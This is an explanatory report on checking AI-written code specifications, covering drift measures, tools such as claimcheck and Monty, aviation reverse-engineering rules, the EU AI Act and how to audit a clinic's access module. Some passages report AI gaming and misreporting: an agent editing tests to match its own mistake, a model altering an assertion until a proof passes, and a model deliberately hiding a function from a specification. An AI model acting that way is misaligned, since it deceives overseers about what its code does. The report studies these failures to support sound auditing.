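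A better measure would be whether each change made something in the documentation false. *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* (2026) comes closer to this by having a model recommend updates to README files. A measurable share of the recommendations were right in the cases the researchers investigated where developers had not made the recommended update. Some updates that developers did make were unnecessary. Updating one page may not be enough. In 30.1% of the documentation failures that Liu and colleagues analysed, the agent stopped at the first plausible page and left other affected pages out of date.

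In Gao and Chen's sample of pull requests, 37.0% of those that changed code also changed documentation, almost the same as De Michele and Tantithamthavorn's 36.8%. The agreement is weak confirmation, since both studies drew on the same public dataset. When agents changed code and documentation in separate steps, they changed the code first 4.7 times as often as the documentation. Documentation written after the code is more likely to describe what the agent built than to constrain it.

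Gao and Chen also studied logs of real coding sessions. Of the agents' interactions with documentation, 60.5% involved instruction files for agents or the agents' own plans and notes, and 1.3% involved reference pages for programming interfaces. Only 7.5% of interactions followed a failure. An agent may therefore never open an outdated manual page, let alone correct it, but an outdated instruction file is more likely to affect its work. *Codified Context* (2026) reports that outdated documents led agents at least twice to write code that conflicted with recent changes to the program's structure.

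### Can a model just write a new specification?

If drift happens because people forget to update a specification, a model could write a new one after every change. *DocSync* (2026) describes a system that does this for documentation. A model writes a new description using the new code, the old description and the changes between versions, and the system checks the result against the code. At best, this makes the description match the code again. But because the check compares the description with the code, a description that repeats a bug in the code will pass.

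Suppose nobody at the shop decided to raise the fee, and an agent changed the default from 8 to 10 by mistake while adding a gift-wrapping option. The regenerated specification lists a fee of 10, which matches the code. The old specification could have exposed the mistake, but the new one has replaced it.

The old specification would disagree with the code in the same way if the owner had chosen the new fee. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from a study of developers who write specifications for agents to build from. If a specification requires a session to expire after 30 minutes and the agent sets 60, the agent has departed from the specification. If the team later decides on 60 without updating the specification, the specification is out of date. The interviewees' checks could detect such a disagreement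 but not determine whether the code or the specification was wrong.

The table compares regeneration with keeping a specification that the owner has approved and checking the code against it.

| What happened | Regenerate the specification | Keep the approved specification |
|---|---|---|
| An agent raised the fee to 10 by mistake | It lists 10, and nobody gets a warning | The check fails, and the owner has the fee restored to 8 |
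| The owner decided to charge 10 | It lists 10, as intended | The check fails, and the owner approves an update |
| The owner approved "free above 100" without spotting the bug, and a developer later corrects the code | It gives the right threshold | The check fails because of the correction |

Keeping the specification fixed takes some of the owner's time whenever the shop changes its policy on purpose. It can also preserve an old mistake, as in the last row, though the failed check gives the owner another chance to notice it.

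A team that regenerates its specification could save the old versions and compare each new one with the last. The change from 8 to 10 would then be visible, as long as both versions include the fee. But this works only because the older version is a fixed standard, and someone still has to read the comparison. If the model also rewords sentences whose meaning hasn't changed, the important difference is harder to spot. And if each new version automatically becomes the standard for the next, an unwanted change that a reader misses once won't appear in later comparisons.

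### PROOF's measure of drift

With PROOF, the system that rebuilt three Python projects from their specifications, an engineer approves edits to the affected parts of a specification before a model changes the code. Zhang and colleagues expect some drift to build up over many such updates, and they propose a way to measure it. A model writes a fresh specification from the current code, and a builder rebuilds the program from the fresh specification and from the maintained one. After *i* updates, the drift is

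Δ*ᵢ* = fidelity of the fresh specification − fidelity of the maintained specification

where fidelity is the share of the tests passed by the current code that the rebuilt code also passes. If the fresh specification has a fidelity of 98% and the maintained one 90%, the drift is 8 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues don't report any measured values, so their paper leaves open how quickly PROOF's specifications drift in practice.

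The shop example shows what the formula can miss. The maintained specification is "free above 100, otherwise 8", but an agent has mistakenly changed the fee in the code to 10. The five tests are the same as before, for orders of 20, 99, 100, 150 and 250.

| Expected fee in the tests for orders of 20 and 99 | Fidelity of fresh specification | Fidelity of maintained specification | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
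| Still 8 | 2/2 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% | 0 points |
| Changed to 10 by the agent | 4/4 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% | 50 points |

In the first row, the current code fails the tests for small orders, so the formula leaves them out and the drift is zero. The failed tests would at least alert the shop. In the second row, the agent has changed the tests for orders of 20 and 99 to match its mistake, so the only test that fails is the one for an order of 100, which was already failing. The measure detects a large difference but counts it as a fault in the maintained specification, even though that specification has the fee the owner wanted. PROOF lets the developer remove the drift by overwriting the maintained specification with the fresh one, which would also erase the record of the right fee.

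In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, every first rebuild from a new specification failed some of the tests, although they assume that the fresh specification is fully accurate. If the fresh and maintained specifications both leave out the same behaviour, the measure can be zero even though both are incomplete. Like fidelity, the measure ignores untested behaviour. Even a tested error can be hard to see in a large project. Seaborn, one of the three projects, has 2,381 tests, so a false statement that causes one failure adds only about 0.04 percentage points to the measure, which ordinary variation between two rebuilds could easily hide.

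### Checking code against an approved specification

*Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes a system that compares code with a specification the project maintains. The specification is a graph of linked parts. A program that doesn't call a model compares this graph with a map of which parts of the code import which others. The program marks a part as verified only if recorded test results support it, and classifies each change by what it could break.

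The map of imports could show that the shipping code has started using the payment code, but only a test of the fee would detect that it has risen from 8 to 10. Users can also choose how much to delegate, from doing everything by hand to letting agents extend the specification unsupervised and reviewing their decisions afterwards. The more the agents can change the specification, the less it serves as a fixed standard for their work.

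A fixed specification works best if it leaves out details that change often. Agarwal and colleagues used a model to classify a sample of specification files from popular public projects, and estimated that 77.6% contained implementation details. Three-quarters of those files named things such as classes, functions or library versions. A developer can rename a function without affecting any customer, but a check against the old name would fail. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the intended behaviour in a lasting specification and treating implementation details as notes on a particular change. The shop's owner could approve two lines, "orders of 100 or more ship free" and "the standard fee is 8", and a model could regenerate a longer description of the code as often as the developers want.

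Checking even two lines of prose requires a person or a model to interpret them. One toolmaker told Agarwal and colleagues that a command for checking code against its specification worked only about half the time. Tests are more definite, but an agent that can edit both the code and the tests can make them agree on the wrong fee. So the owner needs to approve changes to the tests' expected results as well as to the prose. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that tools show such changes separately, with old and new versions side by side.

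This protection depends on people reading what they approve. Most tool users in the interviews read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. In the public projects, bots wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on specification files, although people may have discussed the files elsewhere. If the owner approves an edit without noticing that it raises the fee to 10, the check will enforce the wrong fee from then on.

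## Which checks catch a wrong specification?

A specification can be wrong because it misdescribes the code, is incomplete, or doesn't match what the code was meant to do, and no single check finds all three errors. The shop's function charges 8 for shipping on an order of exactly 100, although the owner wants that order to ship free. The table shows how four checks would treat three specifications of the function, each wrong in a different way.

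| Check | "Free at 100 or more, otherwise 8" (false of the code) | "The fee is 0 or 8" (incomplete) | "Free above 100, otherwise 8" (unfaithful to intent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it as assertions | Caught if a test includes an order of 100 | Missed | Missed |
| Prove it against the code | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Rebuild the code from it | Caught only if a test expects a fee of 8 on an order of 100 | Usually caught | Missed |
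| Compare it with the owner's rule | Missed | Caught | Caught |

A proof and a comparison with the owner's rule would together catch all three. The proof needs only the code, but the comparison can't be done unless someone has written the rule down.

### Checks against the code

Assertions and proofs test only whether a specification is accurate, so a model can pass both by saying very little.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reran a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs written for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition. They contained example tests, but Dafny assumes these pass during the proof and checks them only when the program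 runs. The method's own prompt used this format, so the model was following instructions. The researchers blame the practice of reporting the acceptance rate as if it measured correctness.

One proposed extra check looks for at least one postcondition that uses a definition from a separate specification file. It takes less than a hundredth of a second and finds every missing postcondition, but it also rejects good postconditions that do not use the file and accepts a definition that is always true. The researchers who proposed the check apply it to everything their own system produces. Even so, 11.5% of the system's verified programs for one set of problems and 14.8% for another failed hidden tests. A few of those failures could come from faulty tests or from the translation out of Dafny, but the most likely cause is a specification that required the wrong thing or too little.

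### Finding what is missing

Planting faults in the code and rebuilding the code from the specification, both described earlier, can reveal omissions. Another check is to have a model try to satisfy the specification with a trivial program. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, AlphaVerus, that does this. If such a program exists, like the one that always returns an empty list in the common-elements example, the specification is too weak.

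Trying to verify the code that calls a function can also expose omissions in the function's specification. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small list library. The contract for its "add an item" function stated only that the list afterwards holds some sequence of items, and the function provably meets it. But another function, which returns a list's length, has a precondition that the length fit in an ordinary integer. A program that adds two items and then calls the length function can't be shown to meet that precondition, because the first contract doesn't relate the new list to the old one. The failed proof led to a better contract, which states that the new list is the old one with the item added at the front.

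This check finds an omission only if some caller depends on the missing detail. If no other part of the shop's program relies on the free-shipping threshold, the specification "the fee is 0 or 8" will be enough for every caller.

### Starting from the requirement

A model that sees the code while writing a specification for it may copy the code's mistakes into the specification. Writing the specification from a requirement, before the model sees the code, prevents this.

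The best-known early evidence comes from Defects4J, the collection of real bugs used in the comparison with Daikon described earlier. Postconditions that models wrote from a description of each method caught about one in eight of these bugs. A postcondition written this way can catch a bug only if the description covers the behaviour that went wrong.

Lahiri describes two successors that specify larger units of code. ClassInvGen writes invariants for a whole data structure in C++, and did this better than Daikon or a direct request to a model. One well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for separate functions, which leaves people far less to review. VeriStruct writes specifications and proofs for whole modules in Rust, and verified nearly all the functions in 11 of them. These results show that models can now specify more code at once, but they don't measure how many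 real bugs such specifications catch, so they can't be compared with the one in eight figure.

Writing the specification from the requirement first isn't enough. In the RULER experiment described earlier, most of the faulty programs still didn't receive a contract that matched the requirement. Someone therefore has to check that a formal specification means the same as the requirement behind it.

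### How claimcheck compares meanings

A model can check a formal specification against a requirement by reading both and judging whether they agree. Amster and colleagues argue that seeing the requirement biases this check, because a model that has just read "sort a list" is likely to interpret the formal text as describing sorting. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore separates reading the formal text from judging whether it matches the requirement.

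One of their examples is a function that should remove the front item of an array. Its contract says that the result equals the original from position 0 up to, but not including, the last position. claimcheck works in two steps:

1. A model translates the contract into plain English without seeing the requirement. Here it wrote that the result contains every element except the last.
2. A second model, the judge, compares this translation with the requirement and doesn't see the contract. It reported that the requirement removes the first element and the translation removes the last.

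The test set has 3,234 pairs, each with a requirement and a formal text. The formal texts are Dafny contracts and mathematical statements in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, which are languages for computer-checked proofs. To make faulty pairs, researchers altered one side of a correct pair. A judge could then score well just by noticing signs of editing, so Amster and colleagues also rewrote 1,029 formal texts in ways that kept their meaning, such as merging two postconditions into one with "and", and still counted them as faithful.

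Each score in the table is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs accepted and the percentage of faulty pairs rejected. A judge that accepted everything would score 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in each row, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote claimcheck's translations.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single question | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
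| Single question, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| claimcheck | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

claimcheck's judge also receives the list, so the fairest comparison is with the second row, where the gain is 4.2 to 6.0 points. Most of it comes from fewer false alarms. On Dafny, claimcheck also rejected slightly more of the faulty contracts than the second method (94.5% against 92.3%), but on Lean it rejected fewer (88.4% against 95.9%). Someone who worries more about missed errors than about false alarms might prefer the single question for Lean.

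If 10 of 100 contracts were wrong, claimcheck at its Dafny rates would flag about 9 of them, along with 7 of the 90 correct ones. The programmers in the previous section would have caught about 5 of the 10, but their task was different because they judged each postcondition against code.

Hiding the requirement from the translator seems to matter. When Amster and colleagues let the translator see it, the share of faulty pairs rejected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. A translator that can see the requirement tends to echo it in the translation.

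The two-step method's advantage over a single question shrinks as the judge improves. Much weaker judges gained up to 27 points, while Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge tested, gained 0.6 to 3.9 points over its single-question scores of 91.4% to 94.8%. Asking Gemini a single question with the list did as well, to within a point. For this comparison, the researchers used a version of claimcheck whose judge also sees the formal text. That version had scored lower than the standard one when Claude was the judge, so the standard version might still help Gemini a little.

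Amster and colleagues cite an older test on Lean statements written by models, in which asking directly did better than translating back, scoring 0.85 out of 1 against 0.65, with DeepSeek-V3 in every role. The faults in their own test set are also simple. More than four-fifths of those in Isabelle and Rocq assert the opposite of the original statement, and every text is short enough to take in at once. A specification of a whole program would be a much harder test.

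All 182 faulty Dafny pairs in the set pass the Dafny verifier. The verifier would therefore catch none of these faults, which are the kind claimcheck is meant to find. Passing was a requirement in the collection the pairs come from, so this result doesn't estimate how often verifiers miss errors in practice. claimcheck, in turn, can't catch errors in the code because it doesn't examine the program. It would accept "free at 100 or more" as a faithful version of the owner's rule even though the code does something else.

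Amster and colleagues report that the makers of a benchmark for verified code read its specifications by hand and found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were poorly translated from the task.

### When the requirement is ambiguous

Comparing two texts can't settle what a vague requirement means. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes a tool called Monty that combines translation back into English with tests and a question to the programmer.

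In Monty's example, the requirement is that after an item is inserted into a Java list at a valid position, the value at that position is the inserted item. A model writes several formal versions of this requirement. Monty then uses a model to translate each version back into English and compare it with the original requirement clause by clause. One version covered only positions below the list's current length, which leaves out adding an item at the end, so it scored too low to continue.

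Monty then runs the remaining versions on automatically generated tests, without assuming that the code is right. A failed test may mean that the formal version is wrong or that the code has a bug. So Monty keeps the best version that passes and the best that fails, looks for a case on which they differ, and asks the programmer about that case. In the example, the two versions differ only when someone inserts a null.

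With a fairly small model, this raised the share of returned assertions that were correct from 75% to 91.6% on one set of tasks, and from 64% to 85% on another. The experiments used a program that had the right answers in place of a human programmer. Real people make mistakes about such examples, as the previous section showed, so the gain in practice may be smaller.

### Who chose the properties in larger projects?

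Li and colleagues went beyond single functions with Accord, a system that builds assurance cases for C libraries. An assurance case is an organised argument, with evidence, that a system meets its requirements. Accord's evidence includes proofs checked by Rocq, but people must judge whether the formal contracts express the requirements.

The researchers chose to seek proof of memory safety in all seven of their cases, which means proof that a program never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. For two of the cases, they also sought proof that the functions compute the right results. A model then drafted a plain-language contract for each function, based on the code, any documentation and what the function's callers need.

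People reviewed the work twice. Before the model wrote anything formal, they read the proposed preconditions, each with a justification and a description of the uses it would rule out. After the proofs were done, they compared the final contracts with the plain-language versions they had approved. Li and colleagues estimate that the reviewers, who were engineers and doctoral students, spent between 10 minutes and 8 hours on each case. The total was just under 26 hours for 259 functions, or about six minutes per function. The 6,626 lines of C had 500,617 lines of formal material, so nobody could have reviewed it all line by line.

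Asking what a precondition rules out led one reviewer to a real bug. openHiTLS, a cryptographic library, had code for a digital signature method in which one function stored a buffer of random bytes and another chose the algorithm. Accord's contract required callers to choose the algorithm first, although the storing function worked safely without that. The reviewer tried the opposite order:

1. In a new session, the required buffer length is still 0, so the library accepts an empty buffer.
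2. Choosing the algorithm then sets the required length to 16 but leaves the buffer alone.
3. The next function to use the buffer reads 16 bytes from it, past its end.

The proof didn't expose this bug because the precondition required callers to avoid the dangerous order. A reviewer who checked only whether the proof had succeeded would have missed it. The library's developers have since fixed the code. Li and colleagues warn that reviewers may still overlook omissions and unjustified restrictions, but they didn't measure how often this happens.

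Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, avoided most of this review by choosing a property that needs little explanation. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

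The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes each input to the library. The proofs cover 239 entry points. As Li and colleagues summarise it, the property to be proved requires the test to exit normally on every input below 64 megabytes, without a failed assertion or a memory error of the kind a standard checking tool reports. Ordinary fuzzing tries only a sample of those inputs.

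So the fuzz tests determined how each library would be used, and the property was the same for every library. A reader can judge that property from one sentence, and nearly everyone wants it to hold. But it doesn't cover functions that the tests don't call, or whether a library gives the right answers. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. A reviewer therefore has to trust that model as well.

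Specifying a richer property takes more human involvement. Li and colleagues describe AlphaProof Code, a Google DeepMind project that proved security properties of the software behind the Signal messaging protocol. An agent drafted the specifications under human guidance, and the user approved them before the agent started the proofs.

### Fourteen rounds of self-audit

Proof is rarely practical for a whole application, so some developers have an agent repeatedly check a specification against the source code. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes one such project. The program, a coding assistant with 717,725 lines of code, was built on the assumption that a panel on the screen stays open while an AI request is running. Abenhaïm wanted users to be able to close the panel and reopen it without losing output.

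An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a specification of the change from this request. In each of 14 cycles, a fresh session of the same agent compared the specification with the source code and corrected the specification. The cycles produced about 85 corrections, including Abenhaïm's estimates for five cycles. The list of files to change grew from 110 to 160 as the agent found dependencies it had missed. The thirteenth cycle produced 8 corrections and the fourteenth produced none, so Abenhaïm froze the specification. The agent then wrote the code and checked it against the frozen specification in 17 more cycles, making 116 further corrections.

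Nobody reviewed the code. According to Abenhaïm, the feature worked the first time anyone ran it, and no bug appeared in about thirty later sessions. The whole operation took three days and cost $2,430. This is a single case with no comparison, reported by the person whose company makes the agent, and the source code is not public.

The agent was still finding several errors per cycle after a dozen attempts, which is good evidence that one audit isn't enough. A cycle that finds no errors is weaker evidence that none remain. The finished change touched 189 files, so at least 29 were missing from the list of 160 that had just passed an audit with no corrections. One check of the code found only 2 problems, but another found 13 three cycles later. Fresh sessions of the same model may also share blind spots, as the builders discussed earlier did.

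Checking a specification against the source can show that it misunderstands the existing program, but not that it misunderstands the request, still less that it has settled a question the request left open. For example, when a user reopens the panel, the program has to set up the display, replay old output and show new output as it arrives. The request didn't specify the order of these steps, so the agent chose one and wrote it into the specification. Asked in a public discussion of *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* how to tell whether the agent had chosen correctly, Abenhaïm answered, "I don't." The only human check at that stage was Abenhaïm's skim of the specification, which ended up 55 pages long.

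### Intent has to come from outside the code

Every check of intent described here compares the specification with something that didn't come from the code. Claimcheck uses the written requirement, one of Accord's cases used a US federal standard for digital signatures, and Anthropic and Theorem could rely on the general agreement that software shouldn't crash. Abenhaïm's request covered what the user should see but not the order of the steps, and auditing against the source couldn't fill that gap.

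Checks of intent fail if the requirement has the same fault as the specification. The collection behind claimcheck's Dafny examples includes 60 cases in which its makers weakened the requirement and the contract together. Amster and colleagues left these out of their test because the two texts often still matched. The texts would also match at the shop if a model wrote both the requirement and the contract from the faulty function. One line from the owner, "orders of 100 or more ship free", would be enough for claimcheck to expose the mistake.

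## What can an audit of an AI-built system rest on such a specification?

An auditor needs evidence that doesn't come only from whoever built the software. Such evidence is hard to get when one model has written the code, the tests and the specification.

Suppose a clinic asks a model for a module that lets doctors open their patients' records and keeps everyone else out. The model writes this function:

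```python
def may_open(user, record):
    if user.login.startswith("test_"):
        return True
    return user.role == "doctor" and record.patient in user.patients
```

The list `user.patients` holds everyone the doctor has ever treated, but the clinic meant only the doctor's current patients. The function also lets any account whose name starts with "test_" open any record, because the model used such accounts to test the program and never removed the exception.

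The model then writes the specification "doctors can open the record of any patient they have treated" and four tests. The tests check that doctors can open the record of a current patient, that they can open the record of a patient discharged last year, that they can't open the record of a patient they haven't treated, and that a receptionist can't open any records. All four pass.

### One misunderstanding, three documents

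The code, the specification and the tests agree about discharged patients because the model interpreted "their patients" the same way each time. Using different but closely related models for the three might not have helped, since related models tend to make the same errors.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested agents that wrote programs for engineering simulations and checked their own work before submitting it. In 71 (28.5%) of the completed submissions that failed, the program and the agent's own reference calculations shared an error or untested assumption. In another failure, GPT-5.6 Luna allowed a margin of error larger than the movement it was calculating, so a program that reported no movement would have passed. The 28.5% is a share of failures, so it doesn't show how often such self-checks mislead people overall.

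Using another model as a reviewer only partly solves the problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), lenient AI reviewers accepted most of the wrong code, and strict ones rejected about half of the correct code. Models do worst on rules that are rare in their training data. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted violations of specialist rules in code and asked models from four families to review it. Every model missed a violation of a rule about diagnosis codes, and in a case about aircraft fuel reserves, models confidently defended the wrong rule. All the models reliably caught ordinary boundary errors, such as a misplaced `>`. The experiments were small, but an auditor can expect an AI reviewer to help more with these errors than with specialist rules, such as a clinic's own policy on discharged patients.

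The "test_" accounts are a different problem, because the specification doesn't mention them. Everything it says about the code is true, but a reader will naturally assume that only doctors can open a record. The reader can't tell whether a behaviour is missing from a description because the system lacks it, or because the model never read the relevant code or thought it unimportant. Descriptions of changes have the same weakness. For all but one of the models in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, the most common cause of failure was breaking something that the request had not touched, and a summary of the requested change is likely to leave that out.

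A specification could also be deliberately misleading. A person or model trying to hide a function could leave it out of the specification and the tests while keeping everything else accurate. Error rates measured on honest mistakes don't apply here, because the omission would be wherever the auditor was least likely to look.

### How aviation treats documents written after the code

Aviation regulators dealt with documentation written after the code long before AI. Airborne software normally has to meet the DO-178C standard or its predecessor, DO-178B, under which developers write requirements, design the program, code it, and keep evidence of each step. Some companies wanted to use existing code that lacked these documents. Both standards allow them to write the documents afterwards through reverse engineering, which DO-178C defines as "developing higher level software data from existing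 software data" (quoted in Rierson, *Reverse Engineering*).

The practice worried regulators enough that their international working group, the Certification Authorities Software Team, issued a position paper on it, CAST-18, in 2003. *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems* (Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels, 2016), a study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists the position paper's concerns, which include plans that don't disclose the method, a lack of people who know why the code is as it is, requirements that merely restate the code, and safety functions that the aircraft needs but the code lacks.

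CAST-18 was never binding. According to the FAA's *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)* page, the group's papers were neither policy nor guidance, and the group has been inactive since October 2016. But the standard still applies in full. Applicants who follow *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from the European regulator EASA, have to meet every objective for their software's safety level and produce all the associated documents, even if they write them late.

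Romanski and colleagues explain that in normal development, each step starts from something the team has reason to believe is correct, so a mismatch between requirement and code is evidence that the code is wrong. When the code comes first, nobody knows whether it is correct. A requirement written from it can be shown to match the code, but not to be complete or to describe what anyone wanted. They therefore consider it critical to involve subject experts who know what the system should do. They also recommend asking whether the code does everything in the requirement, whether it does anything more, and whether the translation between the two is right.

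Their example of a door shows what an expert adds. A programmer found that a new, faster latch closed before the door could swing open, and added a delay to hold the latch open longer. The delay kept current flowing through a wire, which overheated and became a fire hazard. A specification written from the code could describe the delay perfectly, but only someone who knew about the wiring would see the danger.

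Thorough documentation can even make a leftover look deliberate. Romanski and colleagues describe debugging code that a programmer forgets to remove. If someone writes a requirement for it and then a test for that requirement, the code no longer looks unused. A more thorough model could likewise list the clinic's "test_" accounts in the specification as a feature.

The study also has evidence that the method can work. It covers 13 approved projects, totalling about 250,000 lines of code, at Verocel, a company that prepares certification evidence and employed two of the three researchers. Staff recorded 2,064 problems that developers had to fix or should have fixed. People found 77% of these by inspection and judgement, and 54% through manual analysis, typically while engineers were writing the higher-level documents. Much of the benefit therefore came from writing the documents. If a model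 writes the requirements, no engineer has to study the code that closely, and the project may produce the same documents without finding the same problems.

CAST-18 and DO-178C (2011) predate today's language models, so neither addresses a model as the author. The closest existing rules concern tool qualification, which DO-178C requires when a tool takes over a step and nobody verifies its output. According to AIA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Aviation*, the aim is to ensure that the tool does the work as well as a person would. A company could avoid qualifying a model by having people verify everything it writes, but it would lose much of the time saved. The FAA expects AI to generate certification documents, according to a roadmap quoted in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, in which Graydon and Lehman (2025) set out to check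 whether any science supported such uses.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's documentation rules apply to high-risk AI systems, not to ordinary software that an AI wrote. They would cover the clinic's module only if it were part of such a system.

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 11* page requires technical documentation to be written before the system goes on the market and kept up to date. The documentation must show that the system complies with the Act and give authorities the information they need to assess compliance. Smaller companies can use a simplified form.

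The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents, which include the system's general logic, its architecture, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. A model can recover the logic and architecture from code, though with the errors described in earlier sections. It can only guess at the reasons for a design choice unless someone recorded them.

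Neither text restricts who or what may write the documentation, or requires the provider to disclose that a model wrote it. Annex IV requires the provider to describe how it developed the system, including any use of pre-trained systems or third-party tools. A provider could reasonably read this as covering a coding model, but Annex IV doesn't mention AI-written documents. The signatures make particular people answerable for the test reports, but they don't show that the signers checked the expected results.

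### How teams replacing old systems check their specifications

Companies that replace old software often depend on recovered specifications, because the people who wrote the original have left. *From Black Box to Blueprint* (Palanisamy and Thiagarajan, 2025) describes a trial by the consultancy Thoughtworks on a system with about 350 screens, more than 650 database tables and no source code for its central part. The team used AI to connect what the screens showed, what the database stored and what the compiled program did.

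The model invented details from the start, so the team recorded where each statement came from and required at least two independent sources for every hypothesis, such as a screen and a database procedure. When they accidentally told the model what they hoped to find, its answers began to fit their expectations, and they had to start again with a model that had not received the hint. Finally, they reviewed the specification with the system's administrators and users. They were highly confident in the result, but they tested only one narrow path through the system, and the client gave the full project to another supplier.

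In another trial, Thoughtworks' *Black box reverse engineering*, an agent explored the business program Odoo through its screens, without access to the source code. When asked how a user creates a sales opportunity, the agent first found a single, suspiciously simple path. Each further run found slightly different branches, so the first description had left out real behaviour without any sign of the omission. The team added a log of database changes after each click, had another tool build a prototype from the specification, and tried running the same tests on the prototype and the original. Differences between the two sometimes exposed flaws in the specification that were harder to spot by reading it. The team still expected gaps that only subject experts could fill, especially where logic isn't visible on a screen.

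These teams could check a doubtful statement against a working system and ask its daily users about it. The clinic's auditor may be able to do neither. If the module is new, no older program shows what should happen to a discharged patient's record, so the clinic has to supply the answer.

### From "look here" to "nothing else"

How much an auditor can rely on the specification depends on the claim. The table lists four claims about the clinic's system, from easiest to hardest to support.

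| Claim | Evidence needed | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| "This is where to look" | A specification with links to the code | `may_open` decides who can open a record |
| "The system does this on tested inputs" | Tests of the live version, with expected results from the clinic | A doctor can't open a discharged patient's record |
| "The function does this on every input" | A proof about the code in use, for a rule the clinic approved | `may_open` approves only doctors now treating the patient |
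| "The system does nothing else" | A check of every route to the records | No record leaves the system without approval from `may_open` |

An auditor can use a recovered specification to decide where to look in the code, even if it contains mistakes. Following a wrong link takes a few minutes. But an auditor who looks only where the specification points could miss code that it leaves out, so the auditor should also search the code for every place that reads a patient record.

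The auditor needs the clinic to supply the right answers for the tested inputs. For example, the auditor asks the clinic's manager whether a doctor should still be able to open the record of someone discharged last year, and the manager says no. The expected result in the model's own test was yes, so correcting that result makes the test fail and exposes the misunderstanding. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) supports this division of work. Giving models a description of the intended behaviour helped their tests catch more faults, but people still had to check the expected results.

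The choice of tests also matters. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) took AI-written solutions that had passed one benchmark's private tests and checked them on LeetCode, a programming practice site. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. At the clinic, none of the four tests uses an account whose name starts with "test_", so they would all pass with or without the exception.

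A proof can cover every account name, but only if the rule being proved is strong enough. Suppose the developers correct the list of patients. The rule "if a doctor is treating the patient, `may_open` approves" is then true, and a verifier will accept it, but it doesn't restrict anyone else. The auditor also needs the reverse: "if `may_open` approves, the user is a doctor treating the patient". The proof of this second rule fails because `may_open` also approves a receptionist with the login "test_anna".

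The auditor must also check that the proof is about the right rule and the right program. *LiveFMBench* (2026) reports a model that couldn't prove a given assertion and changed the assertion until the proof succeeded. The clinic's rule should therefore be in a file that the model can't edit. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of 500 real software issues, guards against a proof about the wrong program. Its joint scoring counts a fix only if the fix passes hidden tests, a verifier accepts the proof, and at least two of three adversarial auditors agree that the program in the proof corresponds to the fix.

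Even a perfect proof about `may_open` doesn't show that the system does nothing else. Suppose the developers remove the "test_" exception, but another part of the program reads the database without calling `may_open` and emails a monthly report that includes patient records. The proof would still be valid even though the records leave the system. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* counts an unintended function as a failure, as it does a function that stops working. Lahiri names authentication modules, which check who a user is, as one place where a single gap in a specification can do outsized harm.

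To support the last claim, the auditor first has to define "else", which here means any record leaving without approval. The auditor then lists every program and account that can read the records, including reports, backups and administrators' tools. The clinic can shorten that list by setting the database to refuse every reader except one small component. The auditor can then read that component in full and compare the database's own log of reads with the approvals from `may_open`. Even then, the evidence can support "nothing else" only for the routes on the list and the version the auditor examined, since a later change could add another route.

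### Reading the specification or sampling the code

The main argument for relying on specifications is that nobody can read all the code. The coding assistant in Abenhaïm's project, described in the previous section, had 717,725 lines. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, one auditor would need almost 3,600 hours, or about two working years, to read it once. Lahiri expects the gap between how much code is produced and how much people examine to keep growing. An auditor who doesn't use a specification will still read only a fraction of the code, and will know less about which parts matter. A specification also contains definite statements that the auditor can test and hold the developer to.

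An auditor who only checks the specification's statements against the code will never find behaviour missing from the specification. To find omissions, the auditor has to choose functions from the code at random, work out what each one does, and check whether the specification describes it.

Suppose a system has 3,000 functions and the auditor checks a random 60 of them this way. If the specification covers all 60 properly, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the system's functions lack proper coverage. That could still be nearly 150 functions. If only one function in the system opens a way around the access rules, the sample has a 2% chance of including it. Random sampling is therefore a good way to judge whether a specification is careful overall, but it is unlikely to find a single dangerous exception.

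So an auditor has reason both to sample most of the system at random and to read in full the few parts where a single omission could cause serious harm. The auditor should choose the sample only after the developers have frozen the code and specification, so that nobody can tidy up the chosen functions in advance. At the clinic, the part to read in full starts with `may_open`, a four-line function with the "test_" exception in its second line.
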